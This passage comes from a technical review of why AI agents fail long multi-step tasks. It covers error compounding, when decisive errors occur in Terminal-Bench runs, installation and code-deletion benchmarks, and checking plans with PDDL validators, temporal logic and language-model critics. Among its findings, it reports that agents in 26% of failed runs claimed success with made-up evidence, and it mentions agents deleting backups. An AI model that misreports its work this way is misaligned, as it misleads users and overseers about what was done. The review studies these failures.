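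The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats this formula as a useful baseline, since nobody has confirmed that agents follow it. According to the survey, long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

### Why real runs differ from the formula

The formula assumes that every error is fatal, which is true only of some tasks. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simple games where a program can work out the best action at every step. In one game, the agent shortens a list by removing elements from left to right. It cannot put an element back, so one wrong removal makes the task impossible to complete. In another, the agent searches a tree for a number, and opening the wrong branch only wastes a step.

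In some settings, small Qwen3 models chose an optimal action more than 60% of the time but still almost never finished the task. The gap between step accuracy and task success was especially large in the list game, probably because errors in it can't be undone, as Rakhsha and colleagues suggest.

If the agent can repair a share r of its errors, the chance of success becomes

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

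With p at 0.99 and r at 0.7, the agent completes 74% of 100-step tasks, about twice as many as it would without repairs.

The other assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose an agent starts in the wrong folder in one run out of five and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other four. It gets 80% of its steps right and succeeds in 80% of its runs, but with p at 0.8, the formula would put its chance of completing 100 steps at practically zero.

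*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its earlier mistakes are in the prompt. The researchers estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgement.

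### When the decisive error happens

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when errors begin in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored only on the final result. The researchers collected 3,843 completed runs by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three agent programs. For a fair comparison, they kept only the 89 tasks with runs from all 21 combinations of model and program. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed.

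Claude Opus 4.6 drafted notes on each run, and two people checked the notes against the full record and decided the final labels. For every failed run, they identified the decisive error, which determined the failure but was not necessarily the first error. They also marked the first visible sign of trouble and the point after which the agent never recovered.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
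|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Last chance of recovery passes | about 12 |
| First visible sign of trouble | about 16 |
| Run ends | 27 |

Most runs had less time to recover than readers might infer from the table. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, and 39% of failed runs had no gap. But 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps, so the time available to intervene varied widely.

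In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it entered a command to find the repository and move into its folder. The command printed nothing and did not move the agent there. GPT-5 continued as if it had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository from a folder that was not in one. Printing the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

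Zhao and colleagues place the point of no recovery in this run at step 6. They use the term to describe what the agent did, without claiming that recovery was impossible. The pages still existed, so in principle the agent could have moved them into the repository even after step 23. Many runs that passed the point of no recovery may therefore not have reached a dead end in the planning sense.

The decisive errors came early, but perhaps not much earlier than they would by chance. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error at each step of a 100-step task, half of its failed runs would contain one by step 38. In the study, the median decisive error came about a quarter of the way through the median failed run. Failed runs also often continued long after the error, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the run.

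The study excludes runs that ended abnormally, which could include runs where an agent stopped its own process. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may make their decisive errors at different points.

### False beliefs about the state

The annotators also gave each decisive error one main cause.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
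| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable approach but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before making a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

The failure categories do not include a separate one for dependency or ordering errors. The closest category, acting before a basic check, is rare. However, unverified assumptions, misread output, ignored evidence and missing checks together account for about 43% of failures. In most of these, the agent was probably wrong about the state of its environment, although some of the assumptions were about the task itself.

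In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared. It began its command with "sudo", which requests administrator rights, and got an error because the system had no program called sudo. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission. It then tried a combined command that would create the folder without sudo and, if that worked, use sudo to create a user group. The same error appeared.

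That second message meant the folder now existed, because the system runs the second half of such a command only if the first half succeeds. Gemini took the message as more evidence that it lacked permission and built the shared folder inside its own home directory. At the end, it checked the access rules and correctly found them in order, but it was checking the wrong folder.

### Why some runs recover

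In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). When signs appeared, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but did so before the point of no recovery in only 37% of failed runs. Some of this difference may come from task difficulty, since errors in easy tasks are often easier to understand.

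Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should reconsider its diagnosis when a repair takes many steps. This seems sensible, because the most wasteful behaviour after the point of no recovery was fixing the wrong problem, which was the main activity in 24% of failed runs but took up 39% of all steps after that point.

In another 28%, the agent mostly ran checks that could no longer change the result. Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point of no recovery. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, usually after the point of no recovery. An early error can therefore also make the agent's final report unreliable.

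### Making the same tasks longer

The Terminal-Bench tasks differ in many ways besides length, so they cannot show the effect of length alone. HORIZON, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthens tasks in a controlled way, by adding necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by combining several short tasks into one. The paper defines a task's horizon as the smallest number of useful actions that can complete it, so an agent's repeated actions don't make the task count as longer.

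The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3,132 runs, of which 36.3% succeeded. In all four areas, the success rate fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length. The drop came after very little lengthening in web tasks, and later in operating system and database tasks. The web and operating system tests started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would exaggerate the initial decline.

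The steepest drop was in a simulation where the agent controls two robot arms.

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If each level added one subtask as hard as the first, and errors were independent, GPT-5-mini's success rate would fall from 92.6% to 86%, 79% and 74% at the next three levels. The actual drop was much larger. The agent had to write all the arm movements in advance, so it could not notice and repair a mistake.

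Longer tasks can also introduce new kinds of error. In one run, the arm tried to grasp a second cube with the gripper that was still holding the first. This precondition violation cannot happen in a task with only one cube. An error rate measured on short tasks will therefore underestimate the errors in longer ones, where steps can interfere with each other.

### What HORIZON counts as a planning error

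A language model sorted the failures into seven categories: environment problems, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, forgotten constraints, accumulated errors and limited memory. Its labels agreed well with a person's on 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84), although two experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

| Area | Runs | Success rate | Failures labelled as planning errors |
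|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | 94.9% |

The "planning error" category includes missing prerequisites and steps in the wrong order, but it also covers inefficient plans, badly formatted commands and syntax errors, so these figures do not measure ordering errors alone. In one database task with this label, the user asked for several statistics about high schools in a county, and the agent wrote a single query that counted the high-poverty schools. The query left out most of the answer, which reordering could not have fixed.

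The category that seems most relevant to how early mistakes grow, accumulated errors, accounts for only 0.1% of operating system failures and none in the other areas. This is weak evidence that errors rarely spread, because the researchers' labelling rule favours the immediate cause at the point where a run goes wrong. An error that spreads may therefore be recorded under its original cause instead.

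The paper's main database example of a planning error is an agent that deletes a backup before a data migration has finished, leaving nothing to restore from if the migration fails. The five-step plan for the database server prevents this error, and the deletion at PocketOS shows that agents can destroy backups in practice. The example only illustrates the category, though, because the database tasks in the experiment asked agents to write queries that answer questions. The 79.3% for those tasks therefore does not measure how often agents delete backups too soon.

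### Installing software in a workable order

Before an agent can test or change a program, it usually has to install the other software the program needs. A Python project often keeps its packages in a "virtual environment", a separate folder that prevents them from interfering with other projects. If the agent installs the packages before creating the environment, both commands may succeed, but the environment will be empty. The program then fails when it tries to load a package that the agent installed elsewhere.

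*Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its example of a "logical order error", one of six error types in its benchmark, EnConda-Bench. The researchers took working installation instructions from 323 software projects and had language models insert mistakes, such as a wrong version number or two steps in the wrong order. The resulting 4,201 sets of instructions contain 9,471 errors. The agent has to find the errors, suggest corrections and produce a working installation.

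The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4 with Repo2Run, an agent program built for this kind of work. It described 52.2% of the errors correctly and suggested a correct fix for 47.3%, but only 22.9% of its installations worked. One reason is that a set of instructions can contain several errors, any of which can stop the installation. Agents also sometimes suggested the right fix and then left it out of the final script.

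Most models reported more errors than the instructions contained. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception on ordering errors, reporting fewer than there were. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the benchmark does not show how common bad ordering is when an agent works from correct instructions.

Software versions create a less obvious dependency. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up DataHub, whose web interface runs on Node, a program for running JavaScript. At step 7, the agent installed Node 17 without any problem, but that version's security library no longer supports an old method the web interface needs. The failure appeared only at step 14, when the agent tested the interface. Repeating step 13 would not have helped, because the wrong version of Node would still have been installed. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes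 more generally that when a workspace persists between commands, an agent can build on earlier work, but earlier mistakes can also persist.

HerAgent is a program that divides an installation into stages and tests each one before continuing. Across four benchmarks with 564 projects, it went back to an earlier stage in only 20 cases. Most faults seem to have been repairable in the stage where they appeared. The count may miss some faults that appeared late, because a language model decides when to go back.

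Installations remain unreliable even with this help. HerAgent, using GPT-5.4, made three attempts to set up each of the 54 projects in the SetupBench benchmark. It succeeded at least once on 49 projects, but all three times on only 25.

A successful installation command is also weak evidence that the program will run. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study of an agent called SetupX in which 90% of projects passed a check that looks for missing packages without running anything, but only 38% passed when the packages had to load. In another test, DeployBench, 102 of 181 failures occurred because the agent stopped too early, after checks that did not cover the required task.

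*ResearchEnvBench* (2026) found a similar gap in research software. Even a minimal run on an ordinary processor worked for only 51.7% to 58.6% of the projects that supported it. The missing pieces were often components that needed separate compilation or small tools for recording results that the program loads by default, and rarely the main packages. The agent has to start the program to discover that these pieces are missing, and starting it is usually one of the last steps.

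### Changing or deleting code that something still uses

Code also depends on other code. Suppose 20 files call a function that looks up customers by name, and an agent changes the function to accept customer numbers instead but updates only 19 of the files. In a language such as Python, the error may not appear until someone uses the feature in the twentieth file, perhaps weeks later.

A safer order is to add the new function beside the old one, switch each file to the new function, search for remaining uses of the old one, and only then delete it. Similarly, a safe way to replace a column in a live database is to add the new column, copy the data, switch the programs over, and then delete the old column. Deleting the old column first would break every program that still reads it and could destroy the only copy of the data.

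In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell which code is safe to delete. They restored code that developers had removed from 34 popular Python projects, keeping only the cases where this broke at least one test file that had passed before. The agent had to remove the obsolete code without damaging anything else. The correct solutions to the 200 tasks delete an average of 257 lines across about 16 files.

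GPT-6 Astra did best, deleting 76% of the obsolete lines on average, but it solved only 23% of the tasks. It succeeded less often on tasks that involved more files. In all 154 of its failed runs, it submitted unfinished work before the time limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved almost as many tasks (21.5%), but it ran out of time in most of its failed runs.

In one task, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's existing tests, which Kimi could not see, failed because it called the missing method. Kimi's test should have checked whether anything still depended on the method.

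To measure this kind of damage, Yuan and colleagues used the 113 tasks in which some tests still passed at the start. The seven models made 791 runs on these tasks, and in 115 of them (14.5%) the agent broke a test file that had been working. In 72 of those 115 runs, it also repaired at least one broken file, so an agent that checked only its repairs could mistake the run for a success.

The agents more often left obsolete code behind or ran out of time than deleted too much. The 115 runs in which they deleted too much were less than a tenth of the 1,201 failed runs, although the true share may be higher because nobody could measure damage in the other 87 tasks. The tasks are harder than some ordinary clean-up work because the agents could not use the final tests to check their changes.

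Telling the agents which files contained obsolete code helped some models more than others. In a smaller set of 40 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 15% to 27.5%, while DeepSeek's fell from 20% to 17.5%, a difference of one task. An agent given the right list of files still has to work out which parts of each file the rest of the program needs.

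## Checking a plan against written rules for each action

If someone has written down what each action requires and what it changes, a program can test a plan before the agent acts. The five main kinds of check overlap but catch different errors.

The database example can illustrate all of them. The server has 300 GB free, and the conversion needs 200 GB. The example uses the stricter rules, under which conversion requires a tested backup and deleting the old copy requires a checked conversion.

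### Simulating the plan

Several of the test results described earlier come from forward simulation, which checks a plan step by step. The program applies the effects of each action in order until it reaches one whose preconditions do not hold, then stops and reports the unmet conditions.

Suppose the agent plans to back up the database on the same disk, convert it, check the result and delete the old copy. The first step is possible, and it adds "local backup" to the state and removes "space". The second step requires both "space" and "tested backup", but neither holds, so the program stops there and reports both as missing.

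The usual program for this is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which checks plans written in PDDL, the standard planning language, and gives advice on fixing flawed ones. Simulation is fast because the program reads each step once, so it can easily handle a plan of a thousand steps.

The position of the first failure can make a plan look worse than it is. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, simulated plans by older models and found that, on average, only the first 2.65 actions could run. Plans from a conventional planner averaged 8.4 actions. One block-stacking plan failed at its first action, taking block a off block c, because the block on c was b. Swapping the names a and b throughout and dropping two needless steps made the plan valid.

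### Linking each condition to the step that provides it

A program can also build a dependency graph from causal links, like those in partial-order planning, and look for threats to them. For a plan with a fixed order, this finds the same impossible steps as simulation, but it also identifies the cause. In the plan above, the conversion fails, but the step to change is the local backup.

The graph is more useful when the agent has chosen its steps but not their order. Suppose the server had only 150 GB free. The agent would have to delete the old copy to make room for the conversion, but it may delete that copy only after checking the converted one, which doesn't exist until the conversion has run. The deletion, conversion and check therefore form a cycle. A program can find cycles by repeatedly removing any step that doesn't depend on another remaining step. If it can't remove every step,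 those left contain a cycle, and no order will work. In this example, the agent needs another source of space, such as a second disk.

Sometimes several steps can provide the same condition, which makes the graph harder to interpret. If the agent deletes the local backup before converting, the deletion frees the space the conversion needs, so the backup no longer threatens it. When steps are unordered, the program may have to try many combinations of links, which is much of what a planner does.

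### Keeping a running total

For a quantity such as disk space, the program has to add up what the steps use and release. If f₀ is the free space at the start, and step i uses uᵢ and releases rᵢ, the free space after step t is

fₜ = f₀ − Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (uᵢ − rᵢ)

and it must not fall below zero at any t. Suppose the agent makes a local backup, converts the database, deletes the backup and deletes the old copy. The free space would go from 300 GB to 100, −100, 100 and back to 300. The total at the end is fine, but the plan is impossible at the second step.

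Quantities can also change while a step is running. If the conversion writes 2 GB a minute for 100 minutes and a log file on the same disk grows by 1.2 GB a minute, the 300 GB of free space runs out after about 94 minutes. A check at the start would have accepted the conversion because it writes only 200 GB. According to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, VAL can handle actions that change a quantity at a given rate. The rates must still be correct, and the size of a converted database is often only an estimate, so a sensible checker would require some spare space.

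### Testing for dead ends

A complete valid plan cannot pass through a dead end, because its remaining steps always lead to the goal. An agent that chooses one step at a time can enter one, so it needs to check whether the goal would still be reachable after the next step.

Like deciding whether a task is free of dead ends, answering that question is PSPACE-complete in general, but a fast test can prove that some states are dead ends. It ignores delete lists, so that facts accumulate and never disappear. Starting with the facts F₀ in the current state, the program computes

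Fᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ ∪ {facts on the add list of any action o with pre(o) ⊆ Fᵢ}

until a round adds nothing new. If part of the goal is still missing, the state is certainly a dead end, because real actions can achieve no more than actions that never delete anything. (This assumes that no precondition requires a fact to be false.) Every round but the last adds at least one fact, so the process ends quickly.

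Suppose the agent skipped the backup and the conversion crashed. The state contains the damaged old copy and some free space, but not "database intact". Backing up and converting both require an intact database, and deleting the old copy requires a checked conversion. No action can add anything to the state, so "converted copy" is unreachable and the program reports a dead end. If there were a backup on another machine and an action for restoring it, the goal would be reachable again.

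But the test can miss dead ends. Suppose the user also wants to keep the original database and a local backup on the 500 GB disk. Three copies need 600 GB, so they won't fit. If the program ignores deletions, the local backup never uses up the space, and the goal seems reachable. A full search by a planner would find the problem here, but on a large task it might run out of time before reaching an answer.

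### Rules about order

Some requirements concern the whole plan, such as "never delete the old copy before checking the new one". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, this becomes

(¬delete) W check

where W means that the first part must hold until the second happens, or for the whole plan if it never does. To test a single plan, the program reads through it and remembers whether the check has happened.

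An added precondition can have the same effect, but one temporal rule can cover many actions and can also require a later action, such as closing a container. The rule above would let the agent convert the database, check it, convert it again and then delete the old copy without checking the second conversion. A better rule would require a check after the most recent conversion.

Model checking extends this to plans with branches. A model checker explores every run a system allows and returns one that breaks the rule, if there is one. Suppose the plan is to test the backup but carry on if the test takes more than an hour. Simulation gives each action one outcome, so it assumes the test succeeds. A model checker also follows the other branch and finds that the agent can convert the database with an untested backup.

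Checking can take a lot of computation, because 30 facts that are each true or false allow more than a billion states. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. They found no approach that was reliable, complete and able to handle large tasks while preserving the meaning of the requirements and the agent's usefulness. They consider writing correct specifications the main bottleneck.

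### Letting a model propose and a program reject

A validator can check plans during the planning process as well as at the end. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop in which a language model suggests a plan and a set of critics examines it. If any critic that checks correctness rejects the plan, the model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback can range from a bare rejection to a full list of errors, and some critics can also suggest repairs. Language models may judge style, but programs such as VAL determine whether the plan is correct.

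With feedback from VAL, the success rate reached 82% in a block-stacking test within 15 rounds, and 70% in a delivery test. GPT-4 on its own solved about a third of a set of 600 block-stacking tasks. When the researchers disguised the names in the block-stacking tasks, the success rate with feedback was only about 10%, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan. A validator can guarantee that any plan it accepts follows the rules, but the model may never produce such a plan.

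The claim in the title holds up less well now that reasoning models solve many classical planning tasks without help, but a validator is still useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the tests on 360 new planning tasks, failed on 115 of them, and a user without a validator would have had trouble telling which plans were wrong.

### Letting a model write the rules and a planner find the plan

Another approach is to have the language model translate the task into PDDL and have a conventional planner search for a plan. The translation usually consists of a domain file with the rules for each action and a problem file with the objects, the starting state and the goal.

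*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates the whole process. A language model first turns the request into a structured list of goals and constraints, then writes both PDDL files. A planner looks for a plan. The model then uses error reports from a validator to choose a specialised language model helper to repair the files. One helper fixes syntax, for example, and another looks for constraints that the translation left out. After at most four rounds, the system translates the plan back into ordinary language.

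The table compares this system with the same model answering directly, over three runs of 50 problems each. The first four rows are classical planning tasks, two of them with disguised names. The other three involve fitting appointments or journeys into a schedule.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
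| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Disguised block stacking | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The planner greatly helped GPT-5.4 on the classical tasks but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved nearly all of them. GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are surprisingly low, given that the older GPT-5 solved much larger tasks in other tests. The scoring may explain part of this, because GPT-5-mini compared each plan with a reference answer, although a planning task can have several correct plans. Scores for the same GPT-5.4 results also varied by up to 12 points when the researchers repeated the judging.

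The very low trip-planning scores are also a poor measure of planning. The reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the departure city. GPT-5.4 may well have done the same.

Translation can also make a capable model worse. On long versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the system raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%. If a model can already solve a task, translation mainly adds a chance of getting the rules wrong.

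### When the rules are wrong

All these methods depend on someone writing the rules correctly. The first set of rules for the database did not require a tested backup. Suppose the agent using those rules plans to convert the database, check the new copy and delete the old one. The plan passes every check even though it doesn't include a backup. The simulation finishes without an error, the graph has no threats or cycles, the free space never falls below 100 GB, and the agent checks the new copy before it deletes the old one.

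An unnecessary precondition can make the check reject a safe plan. Suppose the rules also required a local backup before conversion. The five-step plan would then fail the check at the conversion step, even though it is safe. Adding a local backup to the plan wouldn't help, because the backup would use up the space that the conversion needs. No plan could satisfy these rules, so a planner would report that the task is impossible.

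An extra precondition is usually easier to notice than a missing one, because somebody will ask why a reasonable plan failed, while a missing precondition lets a bad plan run without warning. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, by Lin, Grastien and Bercher, describes a way to repair the rules that starts with a plan people know to be valid and looks for rule changes that would allow it.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of the same name, in which an agent writes PDDL files, runs a planner and revises the files. In one set of tasks, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The task description omits the rule that the arm cannot take a ring from under another one. Models often left this rule out of their files too, and the planner then produced plans that pulled rings from the bottom of a stack.

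Laule and colleagues could detect these errors because they ran each plan in a separate simulator with the correct rules. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of 106 problems in four domains, compared with 74.5% when the model wrote plans directly after step-by-step reasoning. One of PDDLCoder's tools was a second language model that compared the plan with the original description. When this second model was removed, success on the ring tasks fell from 93.3% to 40%, and although the planner still found plans for 101 problems across all four domains, 28 of those plans failed in the simulator.

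Rules can also be correct but too coarse. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues had a planner arrange a trip while language model agents made the bookings. The planner's rules covered places and means of transport, but details such as flight times and hotel check-in appeared only when an agent looked at the offers. An agent could book a flight successfully and still make the rest of the plan impossible. Adding every flight and connection to the rules would have made the planning problem too large, so the researchers checked for conflicts after each booking and planned again if necessary.

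### How accurate are rules that models write?

The best models are now good at describing the starting state and goal of simple tasks. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models the correct action rules and had them write only the problem file. In the classical domains where a program could compare the meaning of two files, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the test, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini matched it in 27% to 84%. The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports only 24.8% to 34.2% for translations into PDDL, but those results come from a 2024 benchmark and no longer describe the best models.

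The results are less clear for tasks with numbers and durations. The files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote for these tasks matched the reference in 7% to 25% of cases, although the planner found a valid plan for at least 96% of them. Many of the mismatched files may have been usable, because even a different choice of what to minimise counted as a mismatch. But a valid plan doesn't prove that a file is right, because VAL checks the plan against the same file. If a model writes the database server's total disk size, 500 GB, as its free space, a plan that needs 400 GB will pass even if less is free.

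Writing the action rules is harder. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of how each action changes the situation, but not its preconditions. Their system checks the syntax of each rule, has a language model look for inconsistencies, and uses planners to test the complete set on one problem. Across ten domains, it recovered 98% of the true preconditions with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 99% with GPT-5-mini, and 97% of the effects with both.

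Even so, in the hardest domain, where a robot mixes drinks, the planner solved only 47% and 33% of the problems. That domain has 109 preconditions and effects. If each had an independent 98% chance of being right, all 109 would be right only about 11% of the time.

The averages may also overstate the quality of the rules. Liu and colleagues counted how many true preconditions the system recovered, but not how many false ones it added. They also counted a problem as solved whenever a planner found a plan under the generated rules. A missing precondition can make a plan easier to find, as the database example shows.

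In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested whether models could correct faulty rules. They used 12 domains in which other researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain came with plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular step. For the database, the five-step plan should work, and any plan that starts by converting should fail at step 1.

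The best model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 for finding the original corrections, on a scale (F1) that penalises both missed and unnecessary changes, but the rules it repaired passed only 82% of the tests on average. The highest average for any model was 92%, which DeepSeek V4 Pro reached when it was given the tests. Rules repaired by a conventional program passed every test, but the program scored only 0.49 for finding the original corrections. It looks for the smallest change that satisfies the tests, even if that change makes no practical sense, while a model can guess from a name like "unlock door" that the action needs a key. The two methods seem complementary, since a model could suggest repairs that make sense and a program could reject those that fail a test.

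Test plans give firmer evidence of whether the finished rules are correct than a model's review does. In an early experiment in *Text2World* (2025), a model asked to tell correct PDDL rules from faulty ones was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Newer models may do better.

### Where usable rules already exist

In some software work, people have already written many of the rules. Code in a typed programming language records what kind of value each function accepts. If an agent changes the customer lookup function but forgets the twentieth file that calls it, the compiler can find that file. This works only if the types are specific enough. A separate type for contact identifiers would have exposed the error when the agent passed a phone number to the "remove" tool.

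Package managers install software together with its dependencies, following rules about versions and conflicts. They can work out a compatible set of packages and an order for installing them, and several can show the result without changing anything. But they can apply only the rules that developers have declared. A package manager could have rejected the version of Node that broke the DataHub installation only if the developers had declared an upper limit.

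Infrastructure tools often have a dry-run mode. Terraform, a widely used program for managing servers and databases, compares a description of the desired setup with what exists and lists everything it would create, change or destroy. The list can reveal that changing a setting would delete a database, because some settings can't be changed in place and Terraform would replace the database with a new one. An agent that sees the deletion can stop before losing any data, and an operator can set Terraform to reject any plan that would destroy that database.

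A dry run covers only the information available to the tool. Terraform can't detect whether a backup is readable or whether a program outside its control still needs the old database. The real run can also fail because of a missing permission or a limit that the preview didn't test. Conditions may change between the preview and the real run, so an agent should apply the exact plan it previewed, and do so soon afterwards.

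## Using language models to check or simulate a plan

The program that checked the two-step database plan accepted it because nobody had written down that a conversion can fail. A language model might flag the missing backup anyway, because its training text includes many accounts of failed conversions. It can also check plans written in ordinary language. But it can reject a sound plan, and its approval doesn't guarantee that a plan is sound, because it can overlook a violation.

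### Four designs

In the simplest design, a model revises its own finished plan. Lu and colleagues tried this in SIMMER, their kitchen simulation. After the model wrote a complete cooking plan, they sent it back with a checklist covering mistakes about the state, violated preconditions, food safety, appliances left on and missing steps. The model reviewed the plan once and returned a corrected version.

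A separate critic checks a plan but leaves the rewriting to the planner. Rezaeian and colleagues built one for tool-calling tasks. It checks that each tool exists, that its inputs have the right form, that its preconditions hold, and that every value a step uses will be available when that step runs. If it finds a fault, it sends the planner the first step that fails and a suggested repair. The planner can submit up to five plans, and the agent starts acting only after the critic has accepted one or rejected all five.

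A model can also check each step while writing the plan. Before committing to a step, it works out what the agent is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. It then checks the step's preconditions, predicts its effects and assesses whether the result would be dangerous. If it finds a problem, it chooses a different step. Lu and colleagues call this "counterfactual foresight simulation", although the model makes all the predictions itself, without a simulator.

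The fourth design examines a few steps at a time. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to translate a household task into temporal logic, then check a finished plan one action at a time. For each action, the model receives a few neighbouring steps on either side and a list of the events in the temporal formula. It then keeps the action, moves it, removes it or inserts a missing prerequisite. The process repeats until the plan stops changing. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea pours the tea twice but never adds tea to the water. The corrected plan adds a tea bag before the hot water and drops the second pouring.

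### Revision and prediction in the kitchen

The table shows the average number of failures per plan in SIMMER's 100 cooking tasks, counting both impossible steps and latent failures.

| Model | No check | Revises finished plan | Predicts state at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.54 | 7.10 | 2.89 |
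| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.53 | 6.76 | 5.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 6.15 | 5.72 | 5.44 |

For GPT-5.4, the share of plans with no failures rose from 13% to 35% with revision and to 54% with prediction. Llama and Qwen gained little from either method, and at most 1% of their plans had no failures.

Part of the improvement from predicting states may come from extra reasoning. GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort when it predicted states but at low effort without a check, and Claude had extended thinking on only when it predicted states. The other models are a better test because their settings stayed the same. DeepSeek's failures still fell by more than half, so the method itself seems to help models capable enough to use it.

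Lu and colleagues also tested the two main parts of the prediction prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Tracking the state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at about 1.1. Asking about safety hazards halved latent failures, to 0.55, and barely changed immediate ones. A model can track where the chicken has been and still leave washing the board out of the plan.

The safety questions and the revision checklist both mention several of the hazards that SIMMER counts, such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables. The results therefore show that models can avoid hazards they are told to look for, but not that they would find unlisted ones. Showing GPT-5.4 examples of latent failures before it planned reduced its failures to 1.70 per plan, almost as low as revision did. Much of the benefit of revision may come from the checklist rather than from reviewing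 the plan.

Prediction was also not clearly better than revision at preventing latent failures. They remained in 17 of GPT-5.4's plans with prediction and 14 with revision, and in 20 of Claude's plans with prediction and 16 with revision. Prediction's main advantage was in preventing impossible steps.

When GPT-5.4 received feedback from the simulator after each action, its immediate failures nearly disappeared but its latent failures increased, and only 10% of its plans were free of failures. Prediction reduced both kinds of failure with about one twenty-fifth as much model use.

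Searching through many predicted outcomes was less successful. Lu and colleagues tried RAP, in which the language model simulates the results of different actions and a search program compares them. RAP produced only two or three steps per task, although the tasks need about 25.

### Temporal rules without the order

Grigorev and colleagues tested their checker on household plans written by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. With Claude as the checker, order errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan. When Llama checked its own plans, they fell only to 15.1. Missing actions stayed at about ten with Claude as the checker, so it hardly helped with the problem that caused most failed plans in the BEHAVIOR household tests.

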